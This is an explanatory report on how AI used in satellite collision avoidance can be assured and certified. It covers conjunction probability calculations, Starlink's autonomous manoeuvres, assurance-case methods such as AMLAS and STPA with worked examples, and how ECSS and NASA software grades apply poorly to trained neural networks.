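# Safety assurance and certification of AI in autonomous spacecraft and orbital traffic management

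## How spacecraft avoid collisions and what AI now decides

Safety assurance means showing, with reasons and evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Certification is a formal statement that a system meets stated requirements, and it is independent only if the body making it neither built nor operates the system. Space engineers developed their versions of both for software that programmers wrote line by line. Both are harder to apply to artificial intelligence that uses learned components, meaning software, such as a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data or from trial and error.

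Satellites already make many collision-avoidance decisions without a person approving each one. About 16,000 working spacecraft were in orbit by mid-2026, up from around 10,000 in 2024, as Pultarova (2026) reported in *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*. They share their orbits with dead satellites, rocket bodies and fragments, and two objects in low orbit usually pass each other at more than 10 km per second. Orbital traffic management is the tracking, warning and coordination that keep these objects apart.

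### From tracking to manoeuvre

The US Space Force maintains a catalogue of objects in orbit, and nearly every operator relies on it. Its sensors detect each object only occasionally, so most of the positions in the catalogue are predictions. Operators can supplement these by publishing an ephemeris, a table of a satellite's predicted positions that accounts for planned burns, but not all do. In its handbook of best practices for collision avoidance, NASA (2026) asks operators in low orbit to predict seven days ahead, with about a hundred positions per orbit. Satellites that dip below 500 km need a new table three times a day because air drag is stronger there.

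Every position in the table should have a covariance, which describes mathematically how uncertain the position is in each direction. A prediction might be accurate to within tens of metres sideways but only to within hundreds of metres along the path.

The next step is screening. Every eight hours, a Space Force squadron moves an imaginary ellipsoid along each satellite's predicted path and notes any other object that enters it. Each entry is a conjunction, or predicted close approach. The operator then receives a message with both objects' predicted positions, velocities and covariances at the moment they come closest.

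Most conjunctions are harmless, and operators sort them by the probability of collision. NASA's *Pc Calculation Approaches* (2024) sets out the usual method:

1. Subtract one predicted position from the other to get the miss.
2. Add the two covariances, so that all the uncertainty sits with one object.
3. Enclose each object in a sphere and merge the two into one sphere, whose radius R is the sum of theirs.
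4. Treat both paths as straight, since the encounter is over so quickly, and look at it head-on. What remains is a flat disc of radius R and a bell-shaped cloud of possible positions.
5. Work out how much of the cloud lies over the disc. That share is the probability of collision.

When the disc is much smaller than the cloud, the calculation reduces to one line:

P ≈ R² / (2 σx σy) × exp[ −½ (x²/σx² + y²/σy²) ]

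Here x and y are the predicted miss distances along the cloud's long and short axes, and σx and σy are the standard deviations along those axes.

Suppose a satellite and a piece of debris have a combined radius of 5 m. The predicted miss is 500 m along the long axis and 100 m along the short one, and the standard deviations are also 500 m and 100 m. The first factor is 25/100,000 and the exponential is e⁻¹, about 0.37, so the probability of collision is roughly 9 in 100,000. The table keeps the predicted miss fixed and changes only the uncertainty.

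| Standard deviations (long axis, short axis) | Probability of collision |
|---|---|
| 5,000 m, 1,000 m | 2.5 in a million |
| 500 m, 100 m | 92 in a million |
| 250 m, 50 m | 18 in a million |
| 125 m, 25 m | less than 1 in a billion |

From the second row down, better tracking reduces the uncertainty about where the objects will be, and the calculated probability of collision falls. This is the usual pattern, and NASA notes that most conjunctions fall to a low level of risk before the closest approach. In the top row, the uncertainty is ten times greater, yet the calculated probability is also lower. *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events* (Hejduk, Snow and Newman, 2019) treats this as a known deficiency of the measure. NASA and the US Department of Defense can also calculate different values for the same approach. Newman (2025), in *Excursus on Calculation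 Differences for Satellite Conjunction Risk Assessment*, says that neither is wrong, because they work from different data.

NASA recommends acting when the probability of a collision exceeds 1 in 10,000. Its handbook gives no clear rule for when to burn, so timing is a matter of judgement. An early burn can be small but may prove unnecessary. Waiting allows better tracking, but if the danger persists, the burn will be larger and more disruptive. The handbook does set a target of about 3 in a million for the collision probability after the burn. In the example, this means widening the miss along the short axis from 100 m to about 280 m.

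A burn changes the satellite's future path, so the operator includes it in a new ephemeris and submits the file for screening to check that avoiding one object has not created a dangerous approach to another. Screening runs every eight hours, and a file that just misses a run may wait up to sixteen hours for its result.

### A thousand manoeuvres a day

SpaceX operates the largest satellite fleet, the Starlink internet constellation, with more than 10,000 satellites. It reports on them twice a year to the Federal Communications Commission, the US regulator that licenses them. In its report of 1 July 2026, SpaceX (2026) counted 65,137 avoidance manoeuvres by its first-generation satellites and 142,015 by its second generation over the six months to 31 May. The total was 207,152, or over 1,100 a day, up from 148,696 in the previous half-year.

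Starlink satellites now move when the probability of collision exceeds 3 in 10 million. This threshold is over 300 times stricter than the 1 in 10,000 that SpaceX gives as the industry standard and NASA recommends. The probability in the worked example, 9 in 100,000, is just below NASA's threshold, so an operator following it would not move, while a Starlink satellite would already have done so. SpaceX has tightened its threshold over the years, having once given it as 1 in 100,000, according to Astronomy's *SpaceX defends Starlink over collision concerns*. The company also applies criteria based on miss distance, which it does not specify. The number of manoeuvres therefore depends on how cautious SpaceX's criteria are as well as on the amount of traffic.

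SpaceX also listed 22 events in which a satellite did not reduce the risk as intended. In 19 of them, the prediction for the other object was poor or late. In the other three, an outage at Space-Track.org, the website that distributes the warnings, delayed the message. By SpaceX's account, all 22 resulted from problems with incoming data, not from how the satellite processed it.

*Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations*, a 2023 paper by Hejduk, Miller and colleagues from NASA, SpaceX and contractors, describes how each satellite plans its maneuvers. The satellite carries a large batch of conjunction messages, in effect a snapshot of everything near its path. About every ten minutes, it recomputes its position and looks 48 hours ahead. If it is about to drift out of its assigned box, it plans a burn and checks the resulting path against the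 messages. If it finds a high-risk conjunction, it alters the path and checks again until one passes. The plan locks twelve hours ahead, and after that only the collision-avoidance software may change it.

No person approves anything in that loop. SpaceX told The Space Review that in the early days, ground controllers double-checked the satellites' decisions.

### Rules, search and learning

People in the field use "AI" to refer to fixed-rule automation, search-based planning and learned components, and the differences between these matter a great deal to anyone who has to check the result.

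Fixed-rule automation follows instructions that a programmer wrote, such as planning a burn if the collision probability exceeds a threshold. Search-based planning generates candidate plans and tests them against written constraints until one passes. A learned component may have no written rules or constraints to review, because its behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numbers adjusted during training.

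The *Machine learning handbook* (2024) from ECSS, which writes common standards for European space projects, counts rule-based systems as AI too. It notes that engineers can inspect, review and test these systems under existing software standards, but that inspecting the code of the more complex learned models makes little sense.

The 2023 paper describes Starlink's collision avoidance system as a fixed threshold with a search around it. Neither the paper nor the July 2026 filing mentions or rules out a trained component in the manoeuvre decision, and SpaceX has not said whether there is one. Elsewhere, the documented learned components advise people. The European Space Agency (ESA) ran a competition to predict which early warnings would become serious. This led to Kessler, an open-source library whose neural networks forecast how a conjunction will develop. NASA's conjunction programme has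 explored classifiers for the go/no-go decision. Neither effort replaces the operator, according to *Satellite Trajectory Optimization via Proximal Policy Optimization for Space Debris Avoidance* (2026).

Less is publicly documented about AI in other functions. ECSS lists attitude control, which keeps a satellite pointing the right way, only as a potential use of AI, though experimenters have since flown learned controllers in orbit. For constellation scheduling, the nearest documented cases concern where satellites fly. Starlink satellites plan their own burns to hold their positions, and NASA built Starling, a group of four small satellites, partly to demonstrate automated reconfiguration. Hejduk and colleagues do not describe either system as learned. SpaceX's filing does not specify how the company divides work among its satellites or whether a trained system is involved. On mission planning,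 ECSS says that NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars uses AI heavily, but does not specify what kind. It adds that European missions use AI mainly on the ground, for jobs such as analysing images and assisting operations staff.

### The argument from traffic volume

The usual case for letting satellites decide starts from the amount of traffic. It needs four premises, and they are not equally strong.

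The number of collision-avoidance decisions grows faster than the number of satellites. Tommaso Sgobba, who directs the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety, told Pultarova that doubling the satellites in a band of altitude roughly quadruples the pairs to watch. This is correct because n satellites form n(n−1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 satellites form 499,500 pairs and 2,000 form 1,999,000. Starlink's manoeuvres more than tripled between 2024 and the year to May 2026, while its fleet grew by about two thirds. If manoeuvres rose with the square of the fleet size, they would have increased about 2.8-fold, which is close to the actual increase. But the number of manoeuvres also depends on the risk threshold that triggers them, so the match is weak evidence that the growth in pairs explains the increase.

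The number of manoeuvres alone makes human approval expensive, but not impossible. Many operators still rely on analysts who are on call around the clock, according to *Collision avoidance*, a page by the German Aerospace Center (DLR). If each manoeuvre took half an hour (a guess, for illustration), Starlink's 1,100 a day would occupy about 70 analysts on eight-hour shifts, which a large company could pay for.

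The argument for automating these decisions depends more on the premise that some dangers appear too late to consult a person. SpaceX's *Stargaze*, a page about the company's own tracking system, describes a case from late 2025. Another operator's satellite was due to pass a Starlink satellite at about 9,000 m. Five hours before the approach, it manoeuvred without warning, and the predicted miss distance fell to about 60 m. The Starlink satellite responded within an hour of the detection. SpaceX argues that requiring human approval might have prevented the response. That may be right, but five hours is not obviously too short for an analyst already on shift. Slow tracking and screening, which SpaceX also mentions, look like the bigger obstacles. Still, manual planning often takes much longer than five hours, and NASA says manoeuvres may take several days to plan and carry out.

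The argument's last premise, that a prompt automated decision is safer than a late human one, faces the most serious objections. Oktenli (2026), in *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver*, argues that an automatic threshold treats a measurement as an order. Two conjunctions with the same probability may call for different actions if one rests on stale data or involves a crewed spacecraft. He wants the machine to have less freedom to act as its data get worse, but he does not want a person to approve every small correction, which he thinks could itself be dangerous. NASA worries about unannounced manoeuvres, because two satellites dodging at once can steer into each other. Agreeing on which operator should move is a separate problem. NASA also asks that every automated system let ground controllers pause or abort a burn.

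If all four premises hold, they support automating decisions, at least those that are frequent or urgent. Using a neural network to make those decisions needs a further argument, because none of the premises involves training. A satellite can apply a threshold and run a search on board, at any hour and for any number of decisions. According to the published description, the busiest fleet in orbit works this way.

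AI might improve decisions about when to manoeuvre. Atmospheric drag varies with space weather, which makes collisions harder to predict, and Sgobba says that satellites are "frequently dodging ghosts", burning fuel to avoid collisions that were never going to happen. A model trained on past predictions might learn when they tend to be wrong. According to *Space AI* (2025), a survey of the field, such models can characterise prediction errors by altitude, solar activity and manoeuvring patterns, and identify the events where the risk estimate is reliable enough to act on.

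A second use for a learned component would be deciding whether to burn early or wait, a choice for which nobody, including NASA, has managed to write a clear rule. *A Markov Decision Process Framework for Early Maneuver Decisions* (2025) treats the choice as a sequence of decisions under uncertainty, looks for a policy that saves fuel, and tests it against historical conjunction messages.

I find it easier to accept a model that corrects uncertainty estimates than one that decides when to burn. Engineers can compare the corrections with where the objects actually went, and can apply an ordinary threshold to the corrected estimates. When a model makes the decision itself, operations in orbit will seldom expose its bad decisions, because dangerous conjunctions rarely end in collision even if nobody acts.

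### Who gets hurt

A bad decision can harm the operator's own mission. Moving the satellite too often wastes fuel and interrupts its work, and the operator may lose the satellite if it fails to move when it should.

A collision also endangers everyone else in orbit. NASA defines risk as likelihood multiplied by consequence, and a collision may produce anything from a handful of fragments to many thousands large enough to cripple another spacecraft. When an operator has more conjunctions than it can avoid, NASA suggests a maneuver threshold ten times more lenient for those that would create little debris, perhaps fewer than 50 pieces. In its prospectus, quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *SpaceX Quietly Admits to a Threat It Helped Create, and Can’t Stop* (2026), SpaceX warns investors that a strike could set off a cascade of collisions and leave its orbits, and potentially others, unusable for an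 extended period.

Small risks also add up across a fleet. Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics at the University of Birmingham, told Pultarova that each avoidance manoeuvre leaves a collision risk of about one in a million, and that Starlink could reach its millionth manoeuvre as early as June 2027. If those risks are independent, a million manoeuvres would give a 63% chance of at least one collision. The inputs are too rough for this to be a forecast, but the calculation shows why a record of safe individual decisions is not enough to establish that a whole fleet is safe.

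An operator uses its own fuel for every burn, but if it skips a burn it needed, it bears only part of the harm from any resulting debris. It can therefore be satisfied with a system that operators of nearby spacecraft would have good reason to reject.

### The example satellite

A hypothetical satellite orbits at about 500 km, inside the band of altitudes that Starlink occupies. It has a thruster and receives conjunction messages from the ground. Without human approval, a neural network on board decides whether to dodge, and when, in which direction and how hard to burn. Its developers trained it by trial and error in a simulator, rewarding it for avoiding collisions and penalizing it for using fuel.

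In the conjunction in the top row of the table, the probability is 2.5 in a million because the tracking is poor. If waiting nearly always turned out well at such low probabilities in training, the network will wait. In conventional software, a programmer could add a check for data too poor to act on, for which NASA publishes a procedure, and a reviewer could see whether the check was there. The network may have learned something equivalent from the covariances in its training data, or it may have learned only that low probabilities are safe. The operator cannot tell which by reading the network's code, and the operators of nearby satellites, which debris from a collision would also endanger, have even less information.

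## Assurance cases for learned components

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. An operator that cannot justify trusting its satellite's neural network by pointing to the code must give other reasons, and an assurance case sets them out. Engineers in nuclear power, rail and defence already write such arguments, usually called safety cases, and researchers have adapted the method to learned components.

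### What a case contains

A claim is a statement that a critic could dispute, such as "the satellite will not maneuver into the path of another object". Evidence is whatever supports the claim, such as test results, analyses and flight records. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, usually by splitting a large claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to settle with evidence. An assumption is something the argument relies on but does not prove, such as the accuracy of incoming conjunction messages.

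A defeater is a reason the argument might fail even though all its evidence is genuine. Suppose a network passes all 10,000 simulated encounters. If its developers trained it in the same simulator, the perfect score may show only that it has learned the simulator's quirks.

Authors often draw an assurance case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, with claims at the top, evidence at the bottom, and context and assumptions at the sides. A reader can quickly spot a claim that has no support beneath it, but still has to judge whether the evidence is good.

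Unlike a compliance checklist, an assurance case has to argue that the finished product is safe. Ruess and Beyene observe in *GNC System Verification and Certification Processes* that the main software standards for cars, aircraft and European spacecraft mostly prescribe how to develop software. They rate these standards among the most effective, but also quote the computer scientist John Rushby's summary of the approach: "Because we cannot demonstrate how well we've done, we'll show how hard we've tried". Following a standard can be part of the evidence in an assurance case.

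NASA's safety office has been moving in this direction. In *Modernizing NASA’s Space Flight Safety and Mission Success (S&MS) Assurance Framework*, Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues (2021) propose that NASA set an objective, such as a 90% chance of bringing back 10 kg of lunar soil, and let the provider choose how to meet it and argue that its approach is good enough. They accept that this makes more work for everyone, because the provider can no longer rely on precedent and independent reviewers have to evaluate solutions they have not seen before.

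A risk score is a number without the reasons for believing it. Poor tracking can make a probability of collision misleadingly low, so an assurance case that used one would also have to argue that the data were good enough to make the figure meaningful.

### The six stages of AMLAS

Assurance cases for conventional software usually assume that engineers can break requirements down to the level of the code, that people can understand the code, and that standard coverage measures show when testing is sufficient. *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023) argues that none of these assumptions holds for a trained network. Their group at the University of York developed a replacement called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). It covers only the learned component, so a European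 space project would have to use it alongside the standards for the rest of its software.

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes six stages, each of which produces one part of the argument and the evidence for it.

1. Scope. The team describes the system, its environment and the component's job, and works out which of the system's safety requirements the component must help to meet. The top claim is that it meets them in that environment. The argument assumes that an earlier hazard analysis found the right requirements.
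2. Safety requirements. Engineers translate these into quantities they can measure on a model. Some concern performance, and others concern robustness, meaning whether performance holds up as conditions vary. The claim is that the translation preserves the original intent, and the evidence is expert review or simulation.
3. Data. The team argues that its data are relevant to the operating domain, complete, accurately labelled and suitably balanced between classes. The evidence is a written justification of these data requirements, a log of how the team gathered the data, and checks of the data against the requirements. The team produces separate sets for development, internal testing and verification.
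4. Training. The claim is that the chosen model meets the requirements on the internal test data and that the developers built it sensibly. Test results support the first half. A log of design decisions, with reasons, supports the second.
5. Verification. People who did not develop the model test it on data the developers have not used, with a deliberate excess of difficult cases. Mathematical proof can sometimes supplement the tests. The evidence includes the results and a justification of the test data.
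6. Deployment. The claim is that the component still meets its requirements inside the real system. Flight hardware may force the developers to store the network's numbers more coarsely, for example, so the team repeats tests on that hardware. It also records its assumptions about operating conditions and plans how to monitor them.

The process is iterative. If verification shows that a model fails in fog, the team may have to rewrite a requirement, collect more foggy images and train again.

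### A wildfire detector

Hawkins and colleagues worked with the Glasgow company Craft Prospect to apply all six stages to ACTIONS, a satellite wildfire-detection system. They describe the result as the first fully developed safety case for a machine-learning component. The design has eight small satellites at 450 km, each carrying a neural network to detect fires in images of the ground, with Oregon as the region of interest. A satellite can send 30 text alerts in 0.12 seconds, whereas 30 full images would fill an eight-minute pass over the ground station.

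The hazard analysis identified two hazards: emergency services might miss a fire or respond to one that does not exist. The team derived four system requirements from these hazards and assigned three to the network.

| Requirement on the whole system | Requirement on the network |
|---|---|
| Locate a fire to within 200 m | Mark no point 6 pixels (180 m) or more outside the real fire |
| Alert emergency services within 3 hours of the fire starting | None, because orbits and radio links determine the delay |
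| Identify 95% of active fires that the satellite images | Detect 95% of real fires above a set intensity |
| Raise no more false alarms than NASA's existing service, about 52 a month | Report fire in a fire-free frame no more than 52 times a month |

The network also had to meet these limits across several types of land, fire sizes, amounts of cloud, seasons and times of day. The false-alarm limit is more lenient than it looks, because the team applied a national figure to Oregon alone. NASA's service produces about 52 false alarms a month across the United States, out of roughly 5,000 detections.

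The developers trained on 2018 Landsat-8 images, mostly of Chile and Argentina. An automatic procedure labelled the fires, and nobody corrected its labels by hand. Hawkins and colleagues warn that this procedure may mistake intense heat in cities for fire. The images' resolution may also be a weakness. The team's data requirements specify a resolution representative of the satellite's camera, which can resolve 10 m per pixel at its finest, but Landsat's pixels are 30 m across. The published evaluation compares image size and spectral range, but not resolution.

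On 1,000 internal test images, the network produced no false alarms and eight misses. Hawkins and colleagues report this as detecting 99.2% of fires, but that figure is based on all 1,000 images rather than only those containing a fire. The network meets the 95% requirement on this test only if at least 160 of the images contained a fire. This may well be true, since the developers deliberately favoured images with fire.

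A team from another organisation then assembled the verification images from New Zealand, North Dakota, Tokyo, New England and the Canadian prairies. The network failed on every urban image, producing many false detections in each. The suspect city labels might explain this, but Hawkins and colleagues do not establish a cause. The network also misplaced a fire in one other image, for reasons they were still investigating. The fires in these images were either under 30 m across, a size the requirements exclude, or over 100 m. The sizes in between, most of which the requirements cover, were not tested.

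Urban land was within the original scope, so these failures broke a requirement. The proposed remedy is to record in the safety case that the network is unsuitable for urban areas. That is a legitimate way to narrow the operating domain, but something then has to enforce the limit, either by switching the detector off over urban areas or by discarding its alerts from them.

The satellites had not flown, so the team carried out the deployment stage as a hardware-in-the-loop simulation with real images of Oregon. NASA's fire records came from a different time of day and could not be used as ground truth, so the team judged the detections by eye at three levels of strictness. For a simulated pass with 921 detections, they counted no errors at the most lenient level, 4 missed fires and 27 false alarms at the middle level, and 7 missed fires and 96 false alarms at the strictest.

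The miss rate is below 1% even under the strictest scoring, well within the requirement. The false alarms are harder to accept. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the strictest scoring "marginally missed" the limit of 52 and that the other two met it, but they compare counts from a single pass with a monthly limit. At 27 false alarms a pass, the system would exceed that limit on the second pass of the month.

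The case does not cover the safety of the whole alert system. That would need a separate argument covering the satellites, the radio links and the fire service's response. The case also defers the question of how software updates would affect its conclusions.

### A planner on a small satellite

ACTIONS shows how to argue about what happens inside a learned component. An assurance case from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) focused instead on how a component interacts with everything around it. That component was MEXEC, a planning program that JPL added to ASTERIA, a small space telescope already in orbit. Operators send up a network of tasks, specifying the conditions each task needs and its expected effects. MEXEC searches for a schedule without conflicts and checks the conditions again as each task runs. The system described in *MEXEC* (Troesch, Mirza and colleagues, 2020) plans from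 written task models and has no learned component.

Smith, Feather and Huntsberger (2019), in *A Formal Model for Assurance Case Development and Efficient Testing*, used an assurance case to decide where to look for problems. The claim in one branch was that MEXEC would not corrupt the spacecraft's software or data, which standard checks already covered well. The claim in the other was that MEXEC's interactions with the operators and the existing flight software were safe. This second claim held only if the team had identified every plausible hazard in those interactions and the design dealt with each one.

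To find the hazards, the team used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as failures of control. Crombie (2025) sets out its four steps:

1. Define the losses and hazards to avoid.
2. Draw the control loops, showing who or what commands what.
3. Identify control actions that would be unsafe.
4. Work out scenarios that could lead to a loss.

The JPL team asked what would happen if each command passing between the operator, MEXEC and the flight software were wrong, missing, early or late. They worked through 26 potential interactions this way. In one, an operator uploads a task network that can execute unsafely, and the safeguard is to check the network's possible execution paths before upload.

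Combinatorial testing, which JPL calls high-throughput testing, supplied efficient test suites with known coverage. It covers combinations of a few conditions at a time without trying every possible combination. Ten on/off settings, for example, have 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen tests include all four on/off combinations of any two settings. These tests can still miss a fault that occurs only when three settings have particular values.

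The hazard analysis reported in *Software Assurance of Autonomous Spacecraft Control* (Smith, Feather and colleagues, 2020) produced useful but modest results. It confirmed that the design already had safeguards against existing hazards and drew attention to one that needed particularly careful implementation. It also identified hazards that would arise only if later experiments used MEXEC's more sophisticated features. The analysis took six meetings of about an hour with the development team, plus preparation between them.

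Runs on a ground testbed showed that ASTERIA reported a command sequence as complete as soon as it started, so MEXEC could begin the next task while the previous one was still running. Troesch and colleagues fixed this by forbidding any task to start during a sequence. They also found, on the ground and in flight, that the imprecise system clock sometimes delayed a task by a second.

MEXEC operated ASTERIA for part of September 2019, photographing targets that included the Moon and New York City. Every task network ran as expected apart from timing slips. This is weak evidence about autonomous planning because the tasks ran in a fixed order, and Troesch and colleagues acknowledge that the flight did not seriously exercise the planner. A second experiment was to test how MEXEC reacted to events, but JPL last heard from the satellite on 5 December 2019. On the testbed, MEXEC recovered all four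 times that the simulated spacecraft built up too much angular momentum.

Much of this approach would carry over to a learned planner, because STPA examines the commands a controller issues, regardless of how it chooses them. Crombie also lists an application to an AI system that processes images. Some safeguards would be harder to carry over. An engineer can check a task network before upload because it is a finite, written plan, but a trained network that makes its decisions in orbit provides no such plan.

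### An argument for the example satellite

The example satellite's operator wants to claim that the network's decisions keep the risk of collision acceptably low for the satellite and its neighbours when the satellite orbits at about 500 km and receives conjunction messages from the ground. A short argument for this could have six premises, each followed here by a note on the state of the evidence.

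1. The developers have identified the ways in which the network's decisions could cause harm, including a burn that clashes with another operator's burn. *Partly supported: STPA can make the search systematic but cannot show that the list is complete.*
2. Measurable requirements cover each of those harms. *Not yet supported: NASA's thresholds do not settle when to burn.*
3. The simulator reproduces the traffic, tracking errors and changes in air drag that the satellite will meet. *Not yet supported.*
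4. The network meets its requirements in scenarios that an independent team has devised, including rare and difficult ones. *Not yet supported for rare cases.*
5. The network behaves the same way on the flight computer, with real messages and the real thruster, as it did in testing. *Obtainable: engineers can test this on the ground with established methods.*
6. A separate mechanism notices when the network leaves its operating domain or is about to break a safety limit, and takes over. *Not yet supported: the satellite has no such mechanism.*

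Premise 3 matters most, because premise 4 depends on it. If the simulator understates the size or irregularity of tracking errors, the network will learn from unrealistic errors and the independent team may test it against the same ones, a problem that more simulated tests would not fix.

AMLAS is less helpful here than it was with wildfires because it is designed mainly for supervised learning, in which a network trains on examples labelled with the right answers. A person can judge whether an image contains a fire, but most conjunctions can't be labelled in the same way because the objects usually miss each other whatever the satellite does. The example network learned by trial and error instead, so the data stage would have to become an argument about the simulator and whether the reward matches the safety requirements.

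Paterson and colleagues leave the extension to this kind of training for future work, but they cite one attempt, on a system that recommends drug and fluid doses for sepsis. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work together to define unsafe treatment, which proved a significant challenge. Premise 2 poses much the same problem.

### Bias, doubt and missing hazards

Developers usually write the case for their own system and want it to succeed, so they may collect evidence that supports the claim and interpret ambiguous results in its favour. The ACTIONS case shows how easily this can happen without bad faith. It uses cut-offs for counting an error that were chosen after the scores were analysed, and it compares a single pass with a monthly limit. But the published case also gives enough detail for a reader to notice these problems, which is an advantage of writing the argument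 down.

Independent challenge is the obvious remedy, and ACTIONS provides direct evidence for it. The developers' test on 1,000 images produced no false alarms, but the outside team's images then showed that the network failed on scenes of cities.

Another remedy is to require critics to look for defeaters and record what they find. This is central to Assurance 2.0, which features prominently in a reading guide to assurance cases from the research institute SRI. Developers can answer a defeater with new evidence, change the design to remove it, or record it as a remaining doubt. In a later project at JPL, engineers built a tool that searches for test cases in which autonomous software fails. The results included bug fixes to MEXEC.

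One defeater for the example satellite is that the network may have learned to treat every low collision probability as safe. A critic could test this with pairs of conjunctions that have the same low probability, one based on good tracking data and the other on poor. The defeater remains unresolved if the network responds to both in the same way. Different responses would be evidence against it for those pairs and similar ones, but not for every conjunction the satellite might face.

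Critics also object that a case can conclude that a system is "acceptably safe" without indicating how likely that conclusion is to be wrong. Small doubts about each premise can add up. If each of the six premises has a 95% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all six are true is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. If they are not independent, it could be anywhere from 70% to 95%.

Most of the numbers assigned to the premises would have to be invented, so they would not settle the matter. A case can use statistical evidence, where it exists, to limit particular claims. Dezfuli and colleagues also want NASA to fix the tolerable level of risk in advance, which at least prevents the provider from choosing a target to suit its results. The remaining doubt about a premise such as the simulator's realism is still a matter of judgement.

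The hardest objection to answer is that an assurance case can address every known hazard and still miss the one that causes an accident. Ruess and Beyene point out that this is a particular problem for autonomous systems, because people mainly want them for environments they cannot fully describe beforehand. In medicine, for example, clinicians using an AI system for prostate cancer diagnosis found that it could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, a hazard the designers' analysis had missed. Paterson and colleagues report that this finding prompted a review of the original hazard analysis.

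Systematic methods such as STPA reduce the number of missed hazards. Monitoring in operation can reveal some of the rest, but someone must then revise the case. Reviewers from outside the project may also think of hazards its developers would not, but they have to be willing to work with an assurance case. At JPL, the software engineers found the format useful for discussion but did not adopt it for their formal review. Smith and colleagues attribute this to reluctance to depart from JPL's established style of review when flying an autonomy experiment was already new for the project.

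## What space software standards require and where they do not fit

Space agencies have detailed software standards that an operator can follow instead of building its argument from scratch. In Europe, these standards come from ECSS and take effect through contracts. A customer such as ESA chooses the requirements that suit the project, and the supplier shows that it has met them. The customer then decides whether to accept the product as fit for the mission, a step called qualification. A company that builds and flies its own satellites is both supplier and customer.

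### Grades A to D

ECSS ties the amount of checking to the harm a failure could cause. Engineers rate each function of a spacecraft by the worst outcome of its failure, whatever the odds of that outcome. Software takes the rating of the most critical function it performs, as the engineering-software company Ansys notes in its summary of the rules. The scale has four levels:

- Catastrophic: loss of life, loss of the system, severe harm to the environment, or a failure that spreads.
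- Critical: loss of the mission, major harm to the environment, or major damage to property.
- Major: the mission continues but is badly degraded.
- Minor: anything less.

The grade depends on both the rating and any compensating provision, meaning something else that prevents the harm if the software fails. The provision can be hardware, other software or a procedure for the operators. ECSS (2025) combines the rating and the provision in its standard for software product assurance, revised in April 2025.

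| Worst outcome of a failure | Grade without a provision | Grade with a provision | Grade of any software in the provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | B | A |
| Critical | B | C | B |
| Major | C | D | C |
| Minor | D | not applicable | not applicable |

The requirement in the last column prevents a supplier from avoiding the strictest checks by adding a second, equally doubtful program. A catastrophic function still needs grade A software to guard it, but that software can be much simpler than the program it monitors.

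A guard is no use if one fault can disable both it and the program it guards, which is called a common-cause failure. ECSS therefore requires both components to take the higher grade if the lower-graded one could make the other fail, for instance by overwriting shared memory. Suppliers can avoid raising the grade by running the two on separate computers or by isolating them on the same one.

### What each grade demands

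Software of every grade goes through the same main reviews, from system requirements through preliminary and critical design to qualification and acceptance. The grade determines how much evidence the supplier brings to them and who produces it. The table draws on the product assurance standard and its companion, ECSS's *Space engineering Software* (2025).

| Requirement | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
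| Tests run every statement in the code | 100% | 100% | by agreement | by agreement |
| Tests take every decision both ways | 100% | 100% | by agreement | by agreement |
| Tests show that each condition in a decision matters | 100% | by agreement | by agreement | by agreement |
| Supplier traces code to design and requirements | yes | yes | yes | no |
| People who did not design or code the software validate it | yes | yes | yes | no |
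| A third party verifies it independently | yes | yes | no | no |

The first three rows are measures of structural coverage, the share of a program that its tests have exercised. For example, a rule might fire the thruster if the probability of collision is high and the data are fresh and the thruster is ready. A single test with all three conditions true runs the firing command, so every statement is covered. Covering both outcomes of the decision takes a second test, in which the thruster does not fire. The third measure, called modified condition/decision coverage, takes four tests, one with all three conditions true and three with a different condition false each time. If a programmer had typed "or" for one of the "ands", these four tests would catch the mistake, but a pair of tests with everything true and everything false would miss it.

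Third-party verification supplements the supplier's own verification and cannot replace any of it. But ECSS requires third-party verification only where the risks justify the cost, and lets the customer accept an independent team inside the supplier's organisation instead.

Unlike ECSS, NASA classifies software mainly by its purpose. Under its 2022 software engineering requirements, NPR 7150.2D, class A covers spacecraft that carry people, class B covers most other spacecraft, and the classes run down to F, which covers office computing. Software of any class is safety-critical if it can cause a hazard or is supposed to control one. NASA requires 100% modified condition/decision coverage for all safety-critical software, whereas ECSS leaves the figure for grade B to negotiation. NASA also limits the complexity of each safety-critical component, measured by the number of independent paths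 through its code. A companion standard, NASA-STD-8739.8B, gives assurance staff a task to match each engineering requirement. Independent verification is mandatory for the largest missions, some medium-sized ones and any others that NASA's safety chief selects.

Despite these differences, both systems are based on the idea that one person states what the software must do, another turns that into code, and a third can trace the requirement to the code or the code back to the requirement.

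### Where a neural network does not fit

ECSS requires suppliers to trace code to the design and the requirements, and to justify any code they cannot trace. For the example satellite, one requirement would be never to burn into the path of another object. A reviewer can find the lines of conventional software that screen a planned path, but in the network this behaviour, if it is there at all, is spread over all the numbers that training adjusted, and no group of them corresponds to the requirement. A supplier could trace the requirement to the simulated encounters meant to teach it and to the tests that check for it. That is worth doing, but it only records what the developers intended the network to learn, which may differ from what it learned.

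Structural coverage fails in a more awkward way, because a network passes too easily. The program that runs the network may be only a few dozen lines long. The program multiplies the inputs by stored numbers, adds up the results, sets negative totals to zero and repeats this for each layer. A single conjunction message could well exercise every statement, decision and condition, giving 100% on all three measures. An untrained network with random stored numbers would score the same, because it runs the same code. NASA's cap on complexity has the same weakness, because the code has only a few, simple paths.

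One could instead count the patterns of neurons that switch on and off. Each artificial neuron is on or off for a given input, so a small network of 200 neurons has 2²⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 10⁶⁰. Many can never occur, but the rest are still too many to test. ECSS also requires suppliers to remove code that can never run. The nearest equivalent in a network is a neuron that stays off for all the training data, but it could still turn on when the satellite meets something unusual.

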